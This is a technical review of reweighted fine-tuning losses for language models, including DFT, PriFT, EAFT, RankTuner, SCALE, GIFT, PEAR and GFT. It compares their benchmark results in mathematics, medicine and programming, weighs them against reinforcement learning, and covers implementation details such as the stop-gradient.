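PSFT scored about a point lower than SFT in mathematics and higher elsewhere. Most of its advantage outside mathematics comes from one test, IFEval, on which the Qwen model scored 73.03% after PSFT and 54.42% after SFT. A short phase of plain SFT before PSFT raised the mathematics average to 48.17% but cut the IFEval score to 55.07%, so preserving the IFEval score depends on limiting the updates from the beginning.

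PSFT scored far higher than DFT on the four tests for which Zhu's group reports both, including 19.4% against 10.7% on AIME 2024. But plain SFT at a quarter of the learning rate, described in the previous section, came close to PSFT. It scored slightly higher than PSFT on both AIME exams, the same on TruthfulQA and four points lower on IFEval. Much of PSFT's benefit may therefore come from smaller updates.

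### Weights from the untouched model

PriFT, also from Wang and colleagues, addresses the feedback loop between DFT's weights and the model's own predictions. Its simpler version, PriFT-prob, multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the starting model gave it:

L = −(b₁ log p₁ + b₂ log p₂ + … + b_T log p_T)

Here b is the starting model's probability for the demonstrated token and stays fixed throughout training. In the "so" and "hence" example, the model moves from 50–50 to 60–40 and stays there because the weights never change, whereas DFT would keep moving it towards 100–0.

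Because the weights are fixed, "whence" keeps its weight of 0.01 even if training makes it likely, so PriFT-prob may suppress tokens that the model needs to learn. The second version, PriFT-mass, uses the token's rank instead of its raw probability. It adds up the starting model's probabilities for the demonstrated token and for every token that was equally or less likely. If the total is at least 0.5, the demonstrated token gets a weight of 1, and otherwise it gets 0.

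Suppose the starting model assigns probabilities of 0.4 to "so", 0.3 to "hence", 0.2 to "thus" and 0.1 to "whence". Adding each word's probability to those of all less likely words gives totals of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so PriFT-mass keeps "so" and "hence" and drops the other two. The most likely word always has a total of 1, even in a flat distribution where its probability is 0.05.

Wang's group compared PriFT-mass with DFT on seven models trained on NuminaMath. The scores are averages over the usual five tests.

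| Model | Average@16, DFT | Average@16, PriFT-mass | Pass@16, DFT | Pass@16, PriFT-mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.48 | 17.96 | 44.33 | 47.59 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.96 | 23.75 | 43.78 | 51.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.41 | 32.69 | 54.23 | 64.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.89 | 40.67 | 53.86 | 69.60 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 20.57 | 20.11 | 45.31 | 48.22 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.36 | 39.21 | 57.41 | 65.58 |
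| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.54 | 33.80 | 54.32 | 61.48 |

PriFT-mass had the higher pass@16 on every model, by 3 to 16 points. Its average@16 was higher on five models and about half a point lower on the other two. Among the base models, its largest lead in average@16 was 4.8 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which shrank to 3.5 over three seeds.

Further tests suggest that it matters whether the reference is frozen before any fine-tuning. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the reference on as few as 2,000 medical examples before freezing it, much of the benefit disappeared. A stronger reference didn't necessarily help either. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached a pass@16 of 59.93% when trained with weights from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 63.71% when trained with its own.

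PriFT-mass also did well outside mathematics. It averaged 42.03% on the medical tests, almost level with ASFT, while PriFT-prob reached only 38.11%, as expected if raw probability penalises unfamiliar facts. In programming, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 51.83% before training on 35,000 coding examples. Its average fell to 43.86% with SFT and 42.19% with DFT, but rose to about 55% with both versions of PriFT.

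### Ignorance or disagreement?

A demonstrated token can have a low probability because the model is unsure what comes next or because it firmly expects something else. DFT cannot distinguish these cases, but they differ in the entropy of the next-token distribution, −Σ p log p over the vocabulary. Entropy is close to zero when the model is nearly certain and high when many tokens are about equally likely.

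A demonstrated token can have a probability of 0.05 because the model gives the remaining 0.95 to one other token, or because it spreads probability about equally over twenty tokens, with the demonstrated one ranked tenth. The table shows the weight each method gives the token in both cases at the start of training.

| Method | Rule for the weight | One confident rival | Twenty equal options |
|---|---|---|---|
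| Plain SFT | Always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DFT | p | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ProFit | 1 if p reaches a threshold (here 0.2), otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EAFT | Entropy of the 20 likeliest tokens, divided by log 20 | 0.07 | 1 |
| IDFT | p raised to a power that depends on p and the entropy | 0.0003 | 0.05 |
| PriFT-mass | 1 if the token ranks high enough, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| RankTuner | p, rescaled by the token's rank and the entropy | 0.16 | 0.06 |

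Diao, Yang and colleagues introduced EAFT (entropy-adaptive fine-tuning) in January 2026 to protect existing knowledge from confident conflicts, in which the model strongly favours a different token from the one in the training data. EAFT gives the training token little weight in these cases and full weight when the model is uncertain. IDFT (in-distribution fine-tuning) and PriFT-mass also give less weight to tokens in confident conflicts. RankTuner gives them more, on the view that confident errors most need correcting.

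EAFT performs much like plain SFT in mathematics. In tests by three other groups, its scores on Qwen2.5-Math-7B were within a point of SFT's and 11 to 15 points below DFT's. This is probably because arbitrary wording mostly occurs where several continuations are plausible. Entropy is high there, so EAFT keeps training on the tokens that DFT benefits from ignoring.

EAFT's main purpose is to prevent forgetting, which these maths scores do not measure. Li, He and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, OpenBookQA and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, to measure general ability after maths training. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average was 48.40% after EAFT, 48.16% after SFT and 45.58% after DFT. The model averaged 43.89% before maths training, so SFT caused no overall loss for EAFT to prevent.

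ProFit, which Liu, Wu and colleagues also introduced in January 2026, selects tokens by probability rather than entropy. It drops every token whose current probability is below a threshold, to stop the model from overfitting to replaceable wording. In the example "Whence x =", a threshold of 0.2 removes "Whence" and leaves the other two tokens with their full SFT pulls of 0.50 and 0.10. This is the same kind of loss as the thresholded NLL in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, which matched 1 − p in mathematics. Li, He and colleagues found that ProFit scored 2 to 6 points below DFT on three models, but 11 to 13 points above plain SFT. In programming, ProFit matched DFT on two of those models and scored four points higher on the third.

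RankTuner combines both signals. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, first posted in February 2026, compare the demonstrated token's rank R with the model's expected rank E, which is the average rank of a token drawn from its own distribution. Their indicator is:

I = 2^(f(R) − f(E)), with f(x) = 1 / log₂(x + 1)

The indicator I falls below 1 when the token ranks lower than expected given the model's uncertainty. RankTuner multiplies the token's existing weight by 1/I, which it estimates from p and the entropy. The existing weight is DFT's p in mathematics and 1 in general fine-tuning. In the context with one high-probability rival token, the demonstrated token ranks second and the expected rank is 1.05, so its weight roughly triples, from 0.05 to 0.16. In the context with twenty equally likely options, its weight hardly changes.

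Yu's group illustrates the idea with the phrase "The answer is, umm essentially" followed by a number. Many words could replace "essentially", so failing to predict it matters much less than confidently predicting the wrong number. The argument assumes that the demonstration is correct. If the mistake is in the demonstration, RankTuner strengthens the update that EAFT would suppress.

Yu and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 NuminaMath solutions. Across five scores, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 37.3% with RankTuner and 34.6% with DFT, and Qwen3-8B averaged 40.7% with RankTuner and 38.6% with DFT. Pass@16 was more than nine points higher with RankTuner on both models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 53.6% after maths training with RankTuner, 42.3% with SFT and 26.5% with DFT.

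It is less clear that entropy is responsible for the improvement. The same experiment included TALR (token-adaptive loss reweighting), which uses DFT's weights with an adjustable exponent and a minimum value. TALR ignores entropy, yet it averaged 37.5% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, slightly above RankTuner, and 39.2% on Qwen3-8B. RankTuner also makes the weights less extreme, so its gains may come mainly from reducing the weight of unlikely tokens less than DFT does. RankTuner's pass@16 was about three points higher than TALR's on both models, which is better evidence that entropy helps.

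Wang and colleagues showed more directly where unlikely tokens matter. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical exam questions, each time using only half of the tokens, selected based on the starting model's predictions.

| Tokens used in training | Medical average (%) |
|---|---|
| All (plain SFT) | 33.37 |
| Most likely half | 30.59 |
| Least likely half | 35.68 |
| Low-entropy half | 27.37 |
| High-entropy half | 33.91 |

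The untrained model scored 31.40%. The useful information was in tokens to which the model assigned low probability and at positions where its predictions were uncertain, the reverse of the pattern that Li, Qiu and colleagues found in mathematics. This supports the reasoning behind EAFT, but EAFT averaged 31.27% in Wang's larger medical test, below plain SFT.

*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* argues that adjusting the weight is not enough, because a low weight does not specify what the model should predict instead. The paper's teacher-guided method, Target-SFT, therefore replaces the model's own share of DFT's target with a blend of the model's distribution and a teacher model's. For "Whence", DFT's target probability is 0.02. If there is only one alternative word and the teacher gives both words equal probability, an even blend raises the target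 to 0.10. If the teacher also gives "Whence" a low probability, the target stays low.

Target-SFT had the highest average in all ten of the paper's combinations of model and dataset. It beat probability weighting by 2 to 5 points on NuminaMath and by 1 to 9 points in medicine. Part of the gain comes from its teacher, usually the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which provides information that the other methods in this section do not use.

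### Undoing an update after training

Li, He and colleagues argue in their September 2026 paper that reweighting methods share a more basic limit, because no positive weight can reverse the direction of the update from a demonstrated token. A smaller weight shrinks the update, and a weight of zero removes it.

This is true but does not show that reweighting is inadequate. Giving a harmful token a weight of zero prevents its update, so there is nothing to reverse. Li, He and colleagues acknowledge that their result concerns the direct effect of one token and that updates from other tokens can still undo what the model has learned. The argument is more relevant to a model that has already learned something harmful through plain SFT, and their method starts from such a model.

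The method, SCALE, has two stages:

1. Plain SFT trains a set of LoRA matrices, called an adapter, on top of the frozen model.
2. Training freezes the adapter as well and learns a gate for each module that the adapter modifies. At every token position, the gate multiplies the adapter's contribution by a number λ.

At λ = 1 the model behaves as it did after SFT, and at λ = 0 the adapter has no effect. Values between 0 and 1 suppress the learned change, negative values reverse it, and values above 1 extrapolate it. The gates are trained for 157 steps on 20,000 of the original examples, only to lower the entropy of the model's predictions, with no reward or loss for matching the demonstrated token.

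The method uses entropy because helpful changes should make the model more certain and harmful ones less certain. Suppose the right token's logit is 3 higher than its only rival's before training, and the adapter reduces that lead to 1. The model becomes less certain, as the right token's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.73. Lowering the entropy pushes λ down. The probability returns to 0.95 at λ = 0 and reaches 0.99 at λ = −1.

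But the same rule can do harm if the adapter has made the wrong token more likely than the right one, for example by turning an original lead of 1 into a deficit of 1. Lowering the entropy then increases λ and makes the wrong token even more likely. Li, He and colleagues state that the method depends on the model still favouring the right answer.

A simple test supported the idea before any gates were trained. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, plain SFT averaged 15.47% on the five maths tests. The average rose to 22.59% when the adapter was switched off wherever it had raised the entropy, and fell to 12.59% when it was switched off wherever it had lowered the entropy. The trained gates scored much higher than either.

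| Model | Plain SFT | DFT | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.47 | 32.81 | 37.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.93 | 37.52 | 43.60 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.00 | 34.66 | 36.57 |

SCALE's leads over DFT are inflated. The researchers trained gates with 42 ranges for λ and reported the range that scored best on the test problems for each model. DFT had no comparable search. A repeat with three seeds on the smallest model gave 37.83% for SCALE and 32.31% for DFT, but it used the range that had already won on those tests. The repeat shows that the result is stable but does not remove the selection effect.

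Both reversal and extrapolation seem to matter in mathematics. In the smallest model, 39% of the gate values during problem-solving were negative and 43% were above 1. Replacing the negative values with zero lowered the score by 17 points, and capping the values at 1 lowered it by 7. These tests altered gates that had adapted to one another during training, so they probably overstate how much the score would fall if the gates were trained within narrower limits. Reversal was less useful in programming. With one gate range on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, removing reversal raised the HumanEval score from 49.8% to 52.6%.

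SCALE also bears on whether DFT works mainly by sharpening. Minimising entropy is pure sharpening, and here it added 22 points to a model trained with plain SFT. Training the same gates to predict the demonstrated tokens instead gave an average of only 16.17%. Much of what plain SFT appears to lose on NuminaMath can therefore be recovered without new information about mathematics. Average@16 rises when a model answers more consistently, so the gain does not mean that the model can solve many more problems.

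### Margins over DFT

Three of these studies trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on NuminaMath and used the same five tests, so one table can show their results. The first row gives DFT's average@16, and the other rows give each method's difference from DFT in the same study.

| Method | Wang and colleagues | Li, He and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFT (score in %) | 36.3 | 37.5 | 34.6 |
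| Plain SFT | −13.0 | −15.6 | −11.2 |
| EAFT | −13.5 | −14.8 | −10.6 |
| ProFit | – | −3.1 | – |
| IDFT | −0.5 | – | – |
| ASFT | −0.3 | – | – |
| TALR | +0.3 | −1.8 | +2.9 |
| PriFT-mass | +3.5 | – | – |
| RankTuner | – | – | +2.7 |
| SCALE | – | +6.1 | – |

The methods in each column used the same data and tests, but the researchers who proposed the new method also chose the settings for the methods they compared it with. PriFT-mass, RankTuner and SCALE each appear only in the column for the paper that proposed them, so none of these studies compares them with one another. PSFT is missing because Zhu's group used a different model and different data.

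Comparisons of margins across columns are not reliable. TALR's result relative to DFT varies by 4.7 points between the studies, which is more than the lead of either PriFT-mass or RankTuner over DFT. The training also differed. Wang's group updated the whole model on 100,000 solutions, Li and He's group used LoRA, and Yu's group used only 10,000 solutions. SCALE's larger margin therefore does not show that it would beat PriFT-mass in a direct test, especially if SCALE's gate range had to be fixed in advance.

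## Can reweighted fine-tuning replace reinforcement learning, or prepare for it?

DFT has matched or beaten RL in some mathematics experiments on small models, but the RL baselines were not always strong. It has so far worked poorly as a first stage before RL. In the one study that lists scores for DFT followed by RL, models that started from DFT scored lower after RL than models that started from plain SFT. PEAR and GIFT, two methods designed to prepare models for RL, led to higher scores after RL than plain SFT did, though only in tests by the groups that proposed them.

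### DFT on the model's own correct answers

Wu and colleagues also compared DFT with RL when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on its own correct answers. They scored both methods by average@16 over the usual five mathematics tests.

| Method | How it works | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Raises the probability of a good answer relative to a bad one, using fixed pairs | 23.20 |
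| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) | Plain SFT on the model's own correct answers | 23.97 |
| PPO | RL on fresh answers, with a limit on the size of each update | 28.66 |
| GRPO | RL on fresh answers, scoring each against others to the same question | 32.00 |
| DFT | The DFT loss on the same correct answers as RFT | 35.43 |

DFT led GRPO by 3.4 points. Over two-fifths of that lead came from AMC 2023, and GRPO was slightly ahead on AIME 2024. DFT on NuminaMath solutions, which needs no reward, came within half a point of GRPO at 31.58%.

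The version trained on the model's own answers does need a reward, because a program has to check 400,000 sampled answers before training starts. DFT avoids repeated sampling during training, so this experiment tests a form of RL that uses less compute. This version is of little use to a developer who cannot check answers.

The RL settings may have limited GRPO's performance. GRPO sampled four answers per question, and a question provides no training signal when all four are right or all four are wrong. If the model solves a question 10% of the time, 66% of its groups of four will provide no signal, compared with 43% of groups of eight. Wu and colleagues report the learning rate and batch size for PPO and GRPO but not the length of the runs, so it is unclear whether GRPO had stopped improving.

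A fair comparison would give each method the same number of sampled answers, tune each method separately, and continue RL until its score levelled off. It would also use several random seeds and test at sampling temperatures below Wu's 1.0, because a temperature of 1.0 favours sharper models.

In *GFT*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran a second comparison on more models. They trained models with SFT and DFT on 100,000 NuminaMath solutions, and with GRPO on 10,000 problems with eight sampled answers each. The table shows average scores across six mathematics tests and includes their own method, group fine-tuning (GFT).

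| Model | Untrained | Plain SFT | DFT | GRPO | GFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.5 | 46.8 | 49.7 | 49.4 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3 | 53.6 | 56.8 | 58.8 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct | 36.6 | 40.0 | 40.8 | 37.8 | 41.3 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.0 | 34.4 | 32.4 | 37.3 | 40.4 |

DFT and GRPO tied on the smallest Qwen model, and each clearly beat the other on some of the remaining models. GRPO barely improved the two instruction-tuned models, while DFT made the LLaMA model worse. Based on these results, DFT can replace a short GRPO run on some models, but we can't yet predict which ones.

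### A near-tie with RL in medicine

On medical exam questions, ASFT, which adds a KL anchor to the DFT loss, comes closest to matching RL. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* compares it on LLaMA-2-7B with GRPO and DAPO, a revised form of GRPO whose changes include discarding groups in which every answer earned the same reward. DAPO averaged 42.25% and ASFT 42.03%. DAPO scored higher on two of the three tests, and ASFT scored higher on MedMCQA, the exam that supplied its training questions. ASFT took about 3% of DAPO's training time.

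The gap between the two RL algorithms is more informative than the 0.22 points between DAPO and ASFT. GRPO averaged 32.53%, about one point above the untrained model, while DAPO gained almost eleven points. The difference between the two is nearly three times DFT's lead over GRPO in Wu's experiment, so a win over a single GRPO run is weak evidence about RL in general.

### Combining demonstrations with rewards

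GFT lies between fine-tuning and RL. For each problem, Gan and colleagues built a group of eight answers: one demonstration from the dataset, three from the larger Qwen2.5-Math-72B and four from the model in training. They scored all eight with a reward and gave each a weight A, calculated as in GRPO.

Suppose the four demonstrations are right and the model gets one of its own four answers right. The five right answers then each have a weight of +0.77, and the three wrong ones each have −1.29. Even if all the model's own answers are wrong, the group still includes the right answers from the demonstrations, so training still gets a signal from problems that are too hard for ordinary GRPO.

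GFT also adjusts the weight of each token according to its probability p:

weight = A · p if p < τ, and A if p ≥ τ

Tokens with probability below the threshold τ get the DFT weight, and tokens above it count in full, as in plain SFT. Accuracy was best with τ near 0.7. At that setting, "Whence" with p = 0.01 gets a hundredth of its SFT weight, and "=" with p = 0.9 gets all of it.

Most of the benefit came from the rewards. On a test from the MATH collection, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 60.7% with plain SFT, 63.9% with the token weights alone, 66.0% with the group rewards alone and 70.5% with both. The larger model's solutions contributed only a little to the gain. Adding them to plain SFT raised the six-test average by about one point, and GFT without them still averaged 52.5%.

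The mix of answers in each group mattered far more. A model trained on groups of two demonstrations and six of its own answers averaged 45.6% on three tests, compared with 24.8% for one trained on groups of eight demonstrations. If all eight demonstrations are correct, they earn the same reward, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

Gan and colleagues also argue that GFT preserves a wider range of solutions, but their pass@k scores do not support this. Pass@k is the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, so extra attempts can never reduce it, yet GFT's average falls from 62.2% at 128 attempts to 61.9% at 256. The scores are also nearly the same as the model's ordinary accuracy on the same tests, so they are probably the average accuracy over all attempts.

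### Why a better start can lead to a worse finish

RL improves a model by comparing its successes with its failures on the same problem. Suppose fine-tuning produces a model that always solves half of the training problems and never solves the rest. Its accuracy is 50%, but its answers to any given problem are all correct or all wrong, so GRPO gets no training signal. Another model that solves every problem 40% of the time starts ten points lower, but a set of eight answers to a problem will include both successes and failures 98% of the time.

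DFT moves a model some way towards the first case, because its sharpening can raise average accuracy while lowering pass@16. RL also tends to sharpen a model, so it might have produced some of DFT's gain anyway.

These reasons for caution also apply to plain SFT. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Gan and colleagues found that SFT followed by GRPO did worse than GRPO alone. But a model that almost never succeeds needs some preparation before reinforcement learning. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Base solved 8.0% of a set of logic puzzles after GRPO alone and 49.5% after SFT followed by GRPO.

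### Starting RL from DFT and ASFT

In *GIFT*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the same GRPO stage starting from several fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning made six passes through 10,000 hard mathematics problems with long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and GRPO then made one pass through 10,000 other problems. The reasoning scores average four mathematics and two programming tests, and the general scores average four tests of knowledge and science.

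| Stage before GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B, general | Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 57.8 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Plain SFT | 55.1 | 59.8 | 34.1 | 47.0 |
| DFT | 50.9 | 49.9 | 31.3 | 46.4 |
| ASFT | 53.6 | 57.6 | 29.2 | 39.1 |
| PSFT | 56.3 | 63.7 | 35.5 | 33.4 |
| GIFT | 59.6 | 64.1 | 39.1 | 55.2 |

DFT and ASFT finished below plain SFT on both models. On Qwen2.5-7B, they even finished below GRPO with no fine-tuning at all.

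The DFT model may have started RL with a lower score, rather than leaving RL too little to explore. Zhao and colleagues list scores from before RL only for SFT and GIFT, so their results don't show which happened. A lower start would fit Zhu's finding that DFT gained almost nothing from long solutions. The GRPO stage lasted only about 78 steps, which left little time to recover from a low start. Zhao's group also used the default settings from the original papers for DFT, ASFT and PSFT.

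The ASFT result conflicts with the one in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*. There, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 42.25% on the medical tests after DAPO alone. Running ASFT first raised the average to 44.10%, while running SFT first lowered it to 40.24%. But DAPO cut ASFT's lead over SFT by more than half, from 8.6 points to 3.9.

The two studies differ in subject, model, RL algorithm and solution length, so both results could hold in their own settings. The simplest reading is that ASFT is a good starting point for RL where it already works well as a fine-tuning method, which it does more reliably in medicine than in mathematics.

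### GIFT and the temperature of SFT

GIFT, which first appeared in January 2026, starts from a known result about RL with a KL penalty. The ideal policy gives each answer its old probability multiplied by e^(R/λ), then rescales the results to sum to 1. R is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. Zhao and colleagues apply this to single tokens, with a reward of 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for the others. If the starting model gives the demonstrated token a probability b, its target probability becomes:

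q = e^β · b / (1 + (e^β − 1) · b)

The other tokens share the remainder in their original proportions. The quantity 1/β acts as a temperature. As β grows without limit, the temperature falls to zero and q approaches 1, the target in plain SFT.

The formula also shows how a fine-tuning stage and an RL stage could be combined. Multiplying a token's odds by e^β in the first stage and by e^(η − β) in the second has the same effect as multiplying them by e^η at once. This fails at zero temperature, because every alternative has a probability of zero and no later multiplication can raise it. However, as in the derivation of DFT, the reward here is for copying the demonstration, whereas the later RL stage rewards correct answers.

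Zhao's group used β = 20 for Qwen2.5-7B and β = 10 for Llama-3.1-8B. For "Whence", with b = 0.01, the targets are:

| Method | Target probability for "Whence" |
|---|---|
| DFT, first step | 0.02 |
| GIFT, β = 5 | 0.60 |
| GIFT, β = 10 | 0.996 |
| GIFT, β = 20 | 0.9999998 |
| Plain SFT | 1 |

At β = 20, the target falls to 0.5 only when a token's starting probability is about two in a billion. GIFT on the Qwen model is therefore almost the same as plain SFT for nearly every token, so its 4.5-point lead after RL is hard to explain. Zhao and colleagues also tried softening the SFT target far more, by mixing in 1% of the starting model's distribution, but this gained only 0.4 points.

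Part of GIFT's lead may be chance. Over a third of it comes from AIME 2024, where the ten-point difference amounts to three problems. Zhao's group also chose β by comparing mathematics scores after RL in a pilot sweep, which favours GIFT over methods run with default settings.

The experiment does provide a rare comparison of scores before and after RL. On four mathematics tests, SFT and GIFT began almost level.

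| Average on four mathematics tests (%) | Before RL, one attempt | Before RL, best of eight | After RL, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 46.6 | 58.0 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GIFT | 46.1 | 63.2 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 27.8 | 44.3 | 29.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GIFT | 27.6 | 44.9 | 34.8 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the model that could solve more problems in eight attempts gained more from RL, as expected from the argument about exploration. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two models were almost level on that measure too, yet GIFT finished nearly six points ahead, a gap that coverage before RL cannot explain.

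### PEAR and the rest of the solution

PEAR, introduced in February 2026 by Zhang and colleagues, addresses a different mismatch. Demonstrations follow paths that another model chose, but in RL the model follows its own. A token that leads into a continuation the model would never write is of little use to it later. PEAR therefore weights each token by how plausible the rest of the demonstration is:

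weight at position t = γ^(T − t) · Δ(t+1) · Δ(t+2) · … · Δ(T)

Each Δ is a token's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the model that generated the data. This is the same kind of importance weight as in iw-SFT, but with the correct denominator, which Qin and Springenberg could not obtain. The discount γ is 0.999.

Suppose one model generated the three tokens "Whence x =" with probabilities of 0.20, 0.80 and 0.90, and the model being trained assigns them probabilities of 0.01, 0.50 and 0.90.

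| Token | Δ | DFT weight | PEAR weight, before discount and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whence | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| x | 0.63 | 0.50 | 1 |
| = | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |

In PEAR, only later tokens affect the weight of "Whence", so it is not penalised for being unlikely. The limits also keep each Δ at or above 0.92, so an earlier token loses most of its weight only if a long stretch of the continuation is implausible.

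Zhang's group tested this on logic puzzles. They fine-tuned two smaller models on about 100,000 correct solutions from Qwen3-8B, using a range of losses, then ran the same GRPO stage on each resulting model. Three of the losses favour likely tokens, as DFT does.

| Loss (% of puzzles solved) | 1.7B, before RL | 1.7B, after RL | 4B, before RL | 4B, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 22.5 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 42.5 |
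| (1 − p^α)/α | 8.8 | 21.3 | 32.5 | 33.8 |
| 1 − p, likely tokens only | 13.8 | 18.8 | 37.5 | 42.5 |
| NLL, likely tokens only | 20.0 | 10.0 | 33.8 | 58.8 |
| PEAR | 20.0 | 45.0 | 32.5 | 63.8 |

On the 4-billion-parameter model, all three DFT-like losses scored more than 22 points above plain SFT before RL. After RL, one was nine points behind, one was level and one was still 16 points ahead. Scores before RL therefore predicted scores afterwards poorly. But the results do not show that favouring likely tokens always hurts, because NLL on likely tokens came second on the larger model, though near the bottom on the smaller one.

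The individual scores are imprecise. Most are multiples of 1.25%, as they would be on a test of 80 puzzles, and on a test that size a score near 40% has a standard error of about five points. In the same table, plain SFT on the smaller model has a pass@128 of 20.0%, which is lower than its single-attempt score. That is impossible if both scores come from the same answers. The table also lists a second PEAR run on that model, which solved only 22.5% of the puzzles after RL.

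Plain SFT with a weak KL penalty, a much simpler method, came close to PEAR on the smaller model. It solved 10.0% of the puzzles before RL and 42.8% afterwards. Stronger penalties did worse, and the strongest ended at 8.8%.

In mathematics, PEAR followed by GRPO beat SFT followed by GRPO on all four models tested. The average gain was four to six points on three of them. On the fourth, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on reasoning, the average was 39% with PEAR and 14% with SFT. That SFT baseline looks damaged, because it scored 36% on MATH500 after GRPO, while the ordinary Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 63%.

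Taking later tokens into account when weighting each token seems to matter. When Zhang and colleagues weighted each token by its own ratio alone, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 30% in mathematics after GRPO, compared with 36% when GRPO followed plain SFT and 41% when it followed PEAR. PEAR also beat SFT on puzzles when they estimated the ratio's denominator with a different Qwen3 model, so it can be used when the model that generated the data is unavailable.

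### Which claims have faced an RL run?

Two such tests have included DFT. It finished below plain SFT in Zhao's experiments and below PEAR in Zhang's plotted results for mathematics and puzzles. PSFT also finished below PEAR, though it did slightly better than plain SFT on reasoning in Zhao's study. The evidence on ASFT is split between medicine and mathematics.

Gan and colleagues ran GRPO after GFT on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. This combination gained more on the harder tests than SFT followed by GRPO, and the full sequence of SFT, GFT and GRPO did best. That sequence includes an extra stage of training with rewards, so its advantage does not come from a better loss alone.

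None of these studies ran RL after iw-SFT, even though its weights come from an RL objective. None compared PEAR, GIFT and GFT with one another. The claim that DFT leaves RL too little to explore is also unresolved. To test it, researchers would need to start RL from DFT and SFT models with equal accuracy but different pass@k, and train both until they stopped improving.

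## What does it take to use these methods?

DFT is easy to try because it adds one line to the loss, takes no more time or memory than plain SFT, and is built into at least one widely used training library. iw-SFT and ASFT need more computing resources because they compare the model with other copies of itself. Predicting which loss will suit a dataset is harder, and commercial experience offers little help so far. Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, trained a 744-billion-parameter model with ASFT but published no plain SFT scores for comparison.

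### The change in code

Any SFT program already computes the log-probability of each demonstrated token, so in pseudocode DFT needs only one new line and one edit:

```
log_p = log-probabilities of the demonstrated answer tokens

# Plain SFT
loss = -sum(log_p) / number_of_tokens

# DFT
weight = stop_gradient(exp(log_p))
loss = -sum(weight * log_p) / number_of_tokens
```

The most serious mistake is to omit the stop-gradient, because training then pushes unlikely demonstrated tokens down instead of up.

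A mismatch in array shapes is harder to notice. In PyTorch, the usual library for this work, the standard lookup can return the probabilities as a column while the losses form a flat list. Multiplying the two produces a grid of every loss times every probability, with no error message. The mean of that grid is the mean loss times the mean probability, so the program runs plain SFT with the loss scaled down.

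A developer can catch both mistakes by checking the gradient on one unlikely token. The values below are for "Whence" in the three-token example, before dividing by the number of tokens. A negative gradient raises the logit.

| Version of the loss | Gradient on the logit of "Whence" |
|---|---|
| Plain SFT | −0.99 |
| DFT | −0.0099 |
| DFT without the stop-gradient | +0.036 |
| DFT with the shape mistake | −0.47 |
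| DFT with weights rescaled to average 1 | −0.021 |

### Rescaling the weights

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of tokens (last row of the table) makes the loss 1.25 times larger when the mean weight is 0.8, and 20 times larger when it is 0.05. AdamW largely cancels a constant factor, but this factor varies between batches and shrinks as the model learns, so it acts like an unplanned learning-rate schedule. In ASFT, it also weakens the KL anchor relative to the DFT term. If the mean weight is 0.5, for example, the DFT term doubles while the anchor stays the same.

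Rescaling the token weights within each solution changes the method further, because it removes differences in average weight between solutions. If the weights average 0.9 in one solution and 0.3 in another, DFT gives the second a third as much weight per token, but rescaling each solution separately gives both the same average.

Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of rescaling on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The scores are average@16 over the five mathematics tests.

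| Method | Original weights | Average of 1 in each batch | Average of 1 in each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | 35.89 | 35.77 | 37.45 |
| IDFT | 35.46 | 38.18 | 36.17 |
| TALR | 36.70 | 37.22 | 35.61 |
| PriFT-mass | 40.67 | 40.16 | 40.54 |

The ranking of DFT, IDFT and TALR depends on the rescaling, and each of them beats the other two in one column. Some of this is random variation, since standard deviations over three seeds ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 points for these three methods. Even so, anyone copying a loss from a paper should copy its rescaling too, and a lead of a point or two over a similar method may disappear with a different rescaling.

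### The cost of extra models

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports the time and memory that each method needed on LLaMA-2-7B.

| Method | Time (hours) | Memory (GB) | Time relative to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 0.52 | 39 | 1.0 |
| DFT | 0.52 | 39 | 1.0 |
| ASFT with LoRA | 0.59 | 41 | 1.1 |
| ASFT | 0.65 | 88 | 1.2 |
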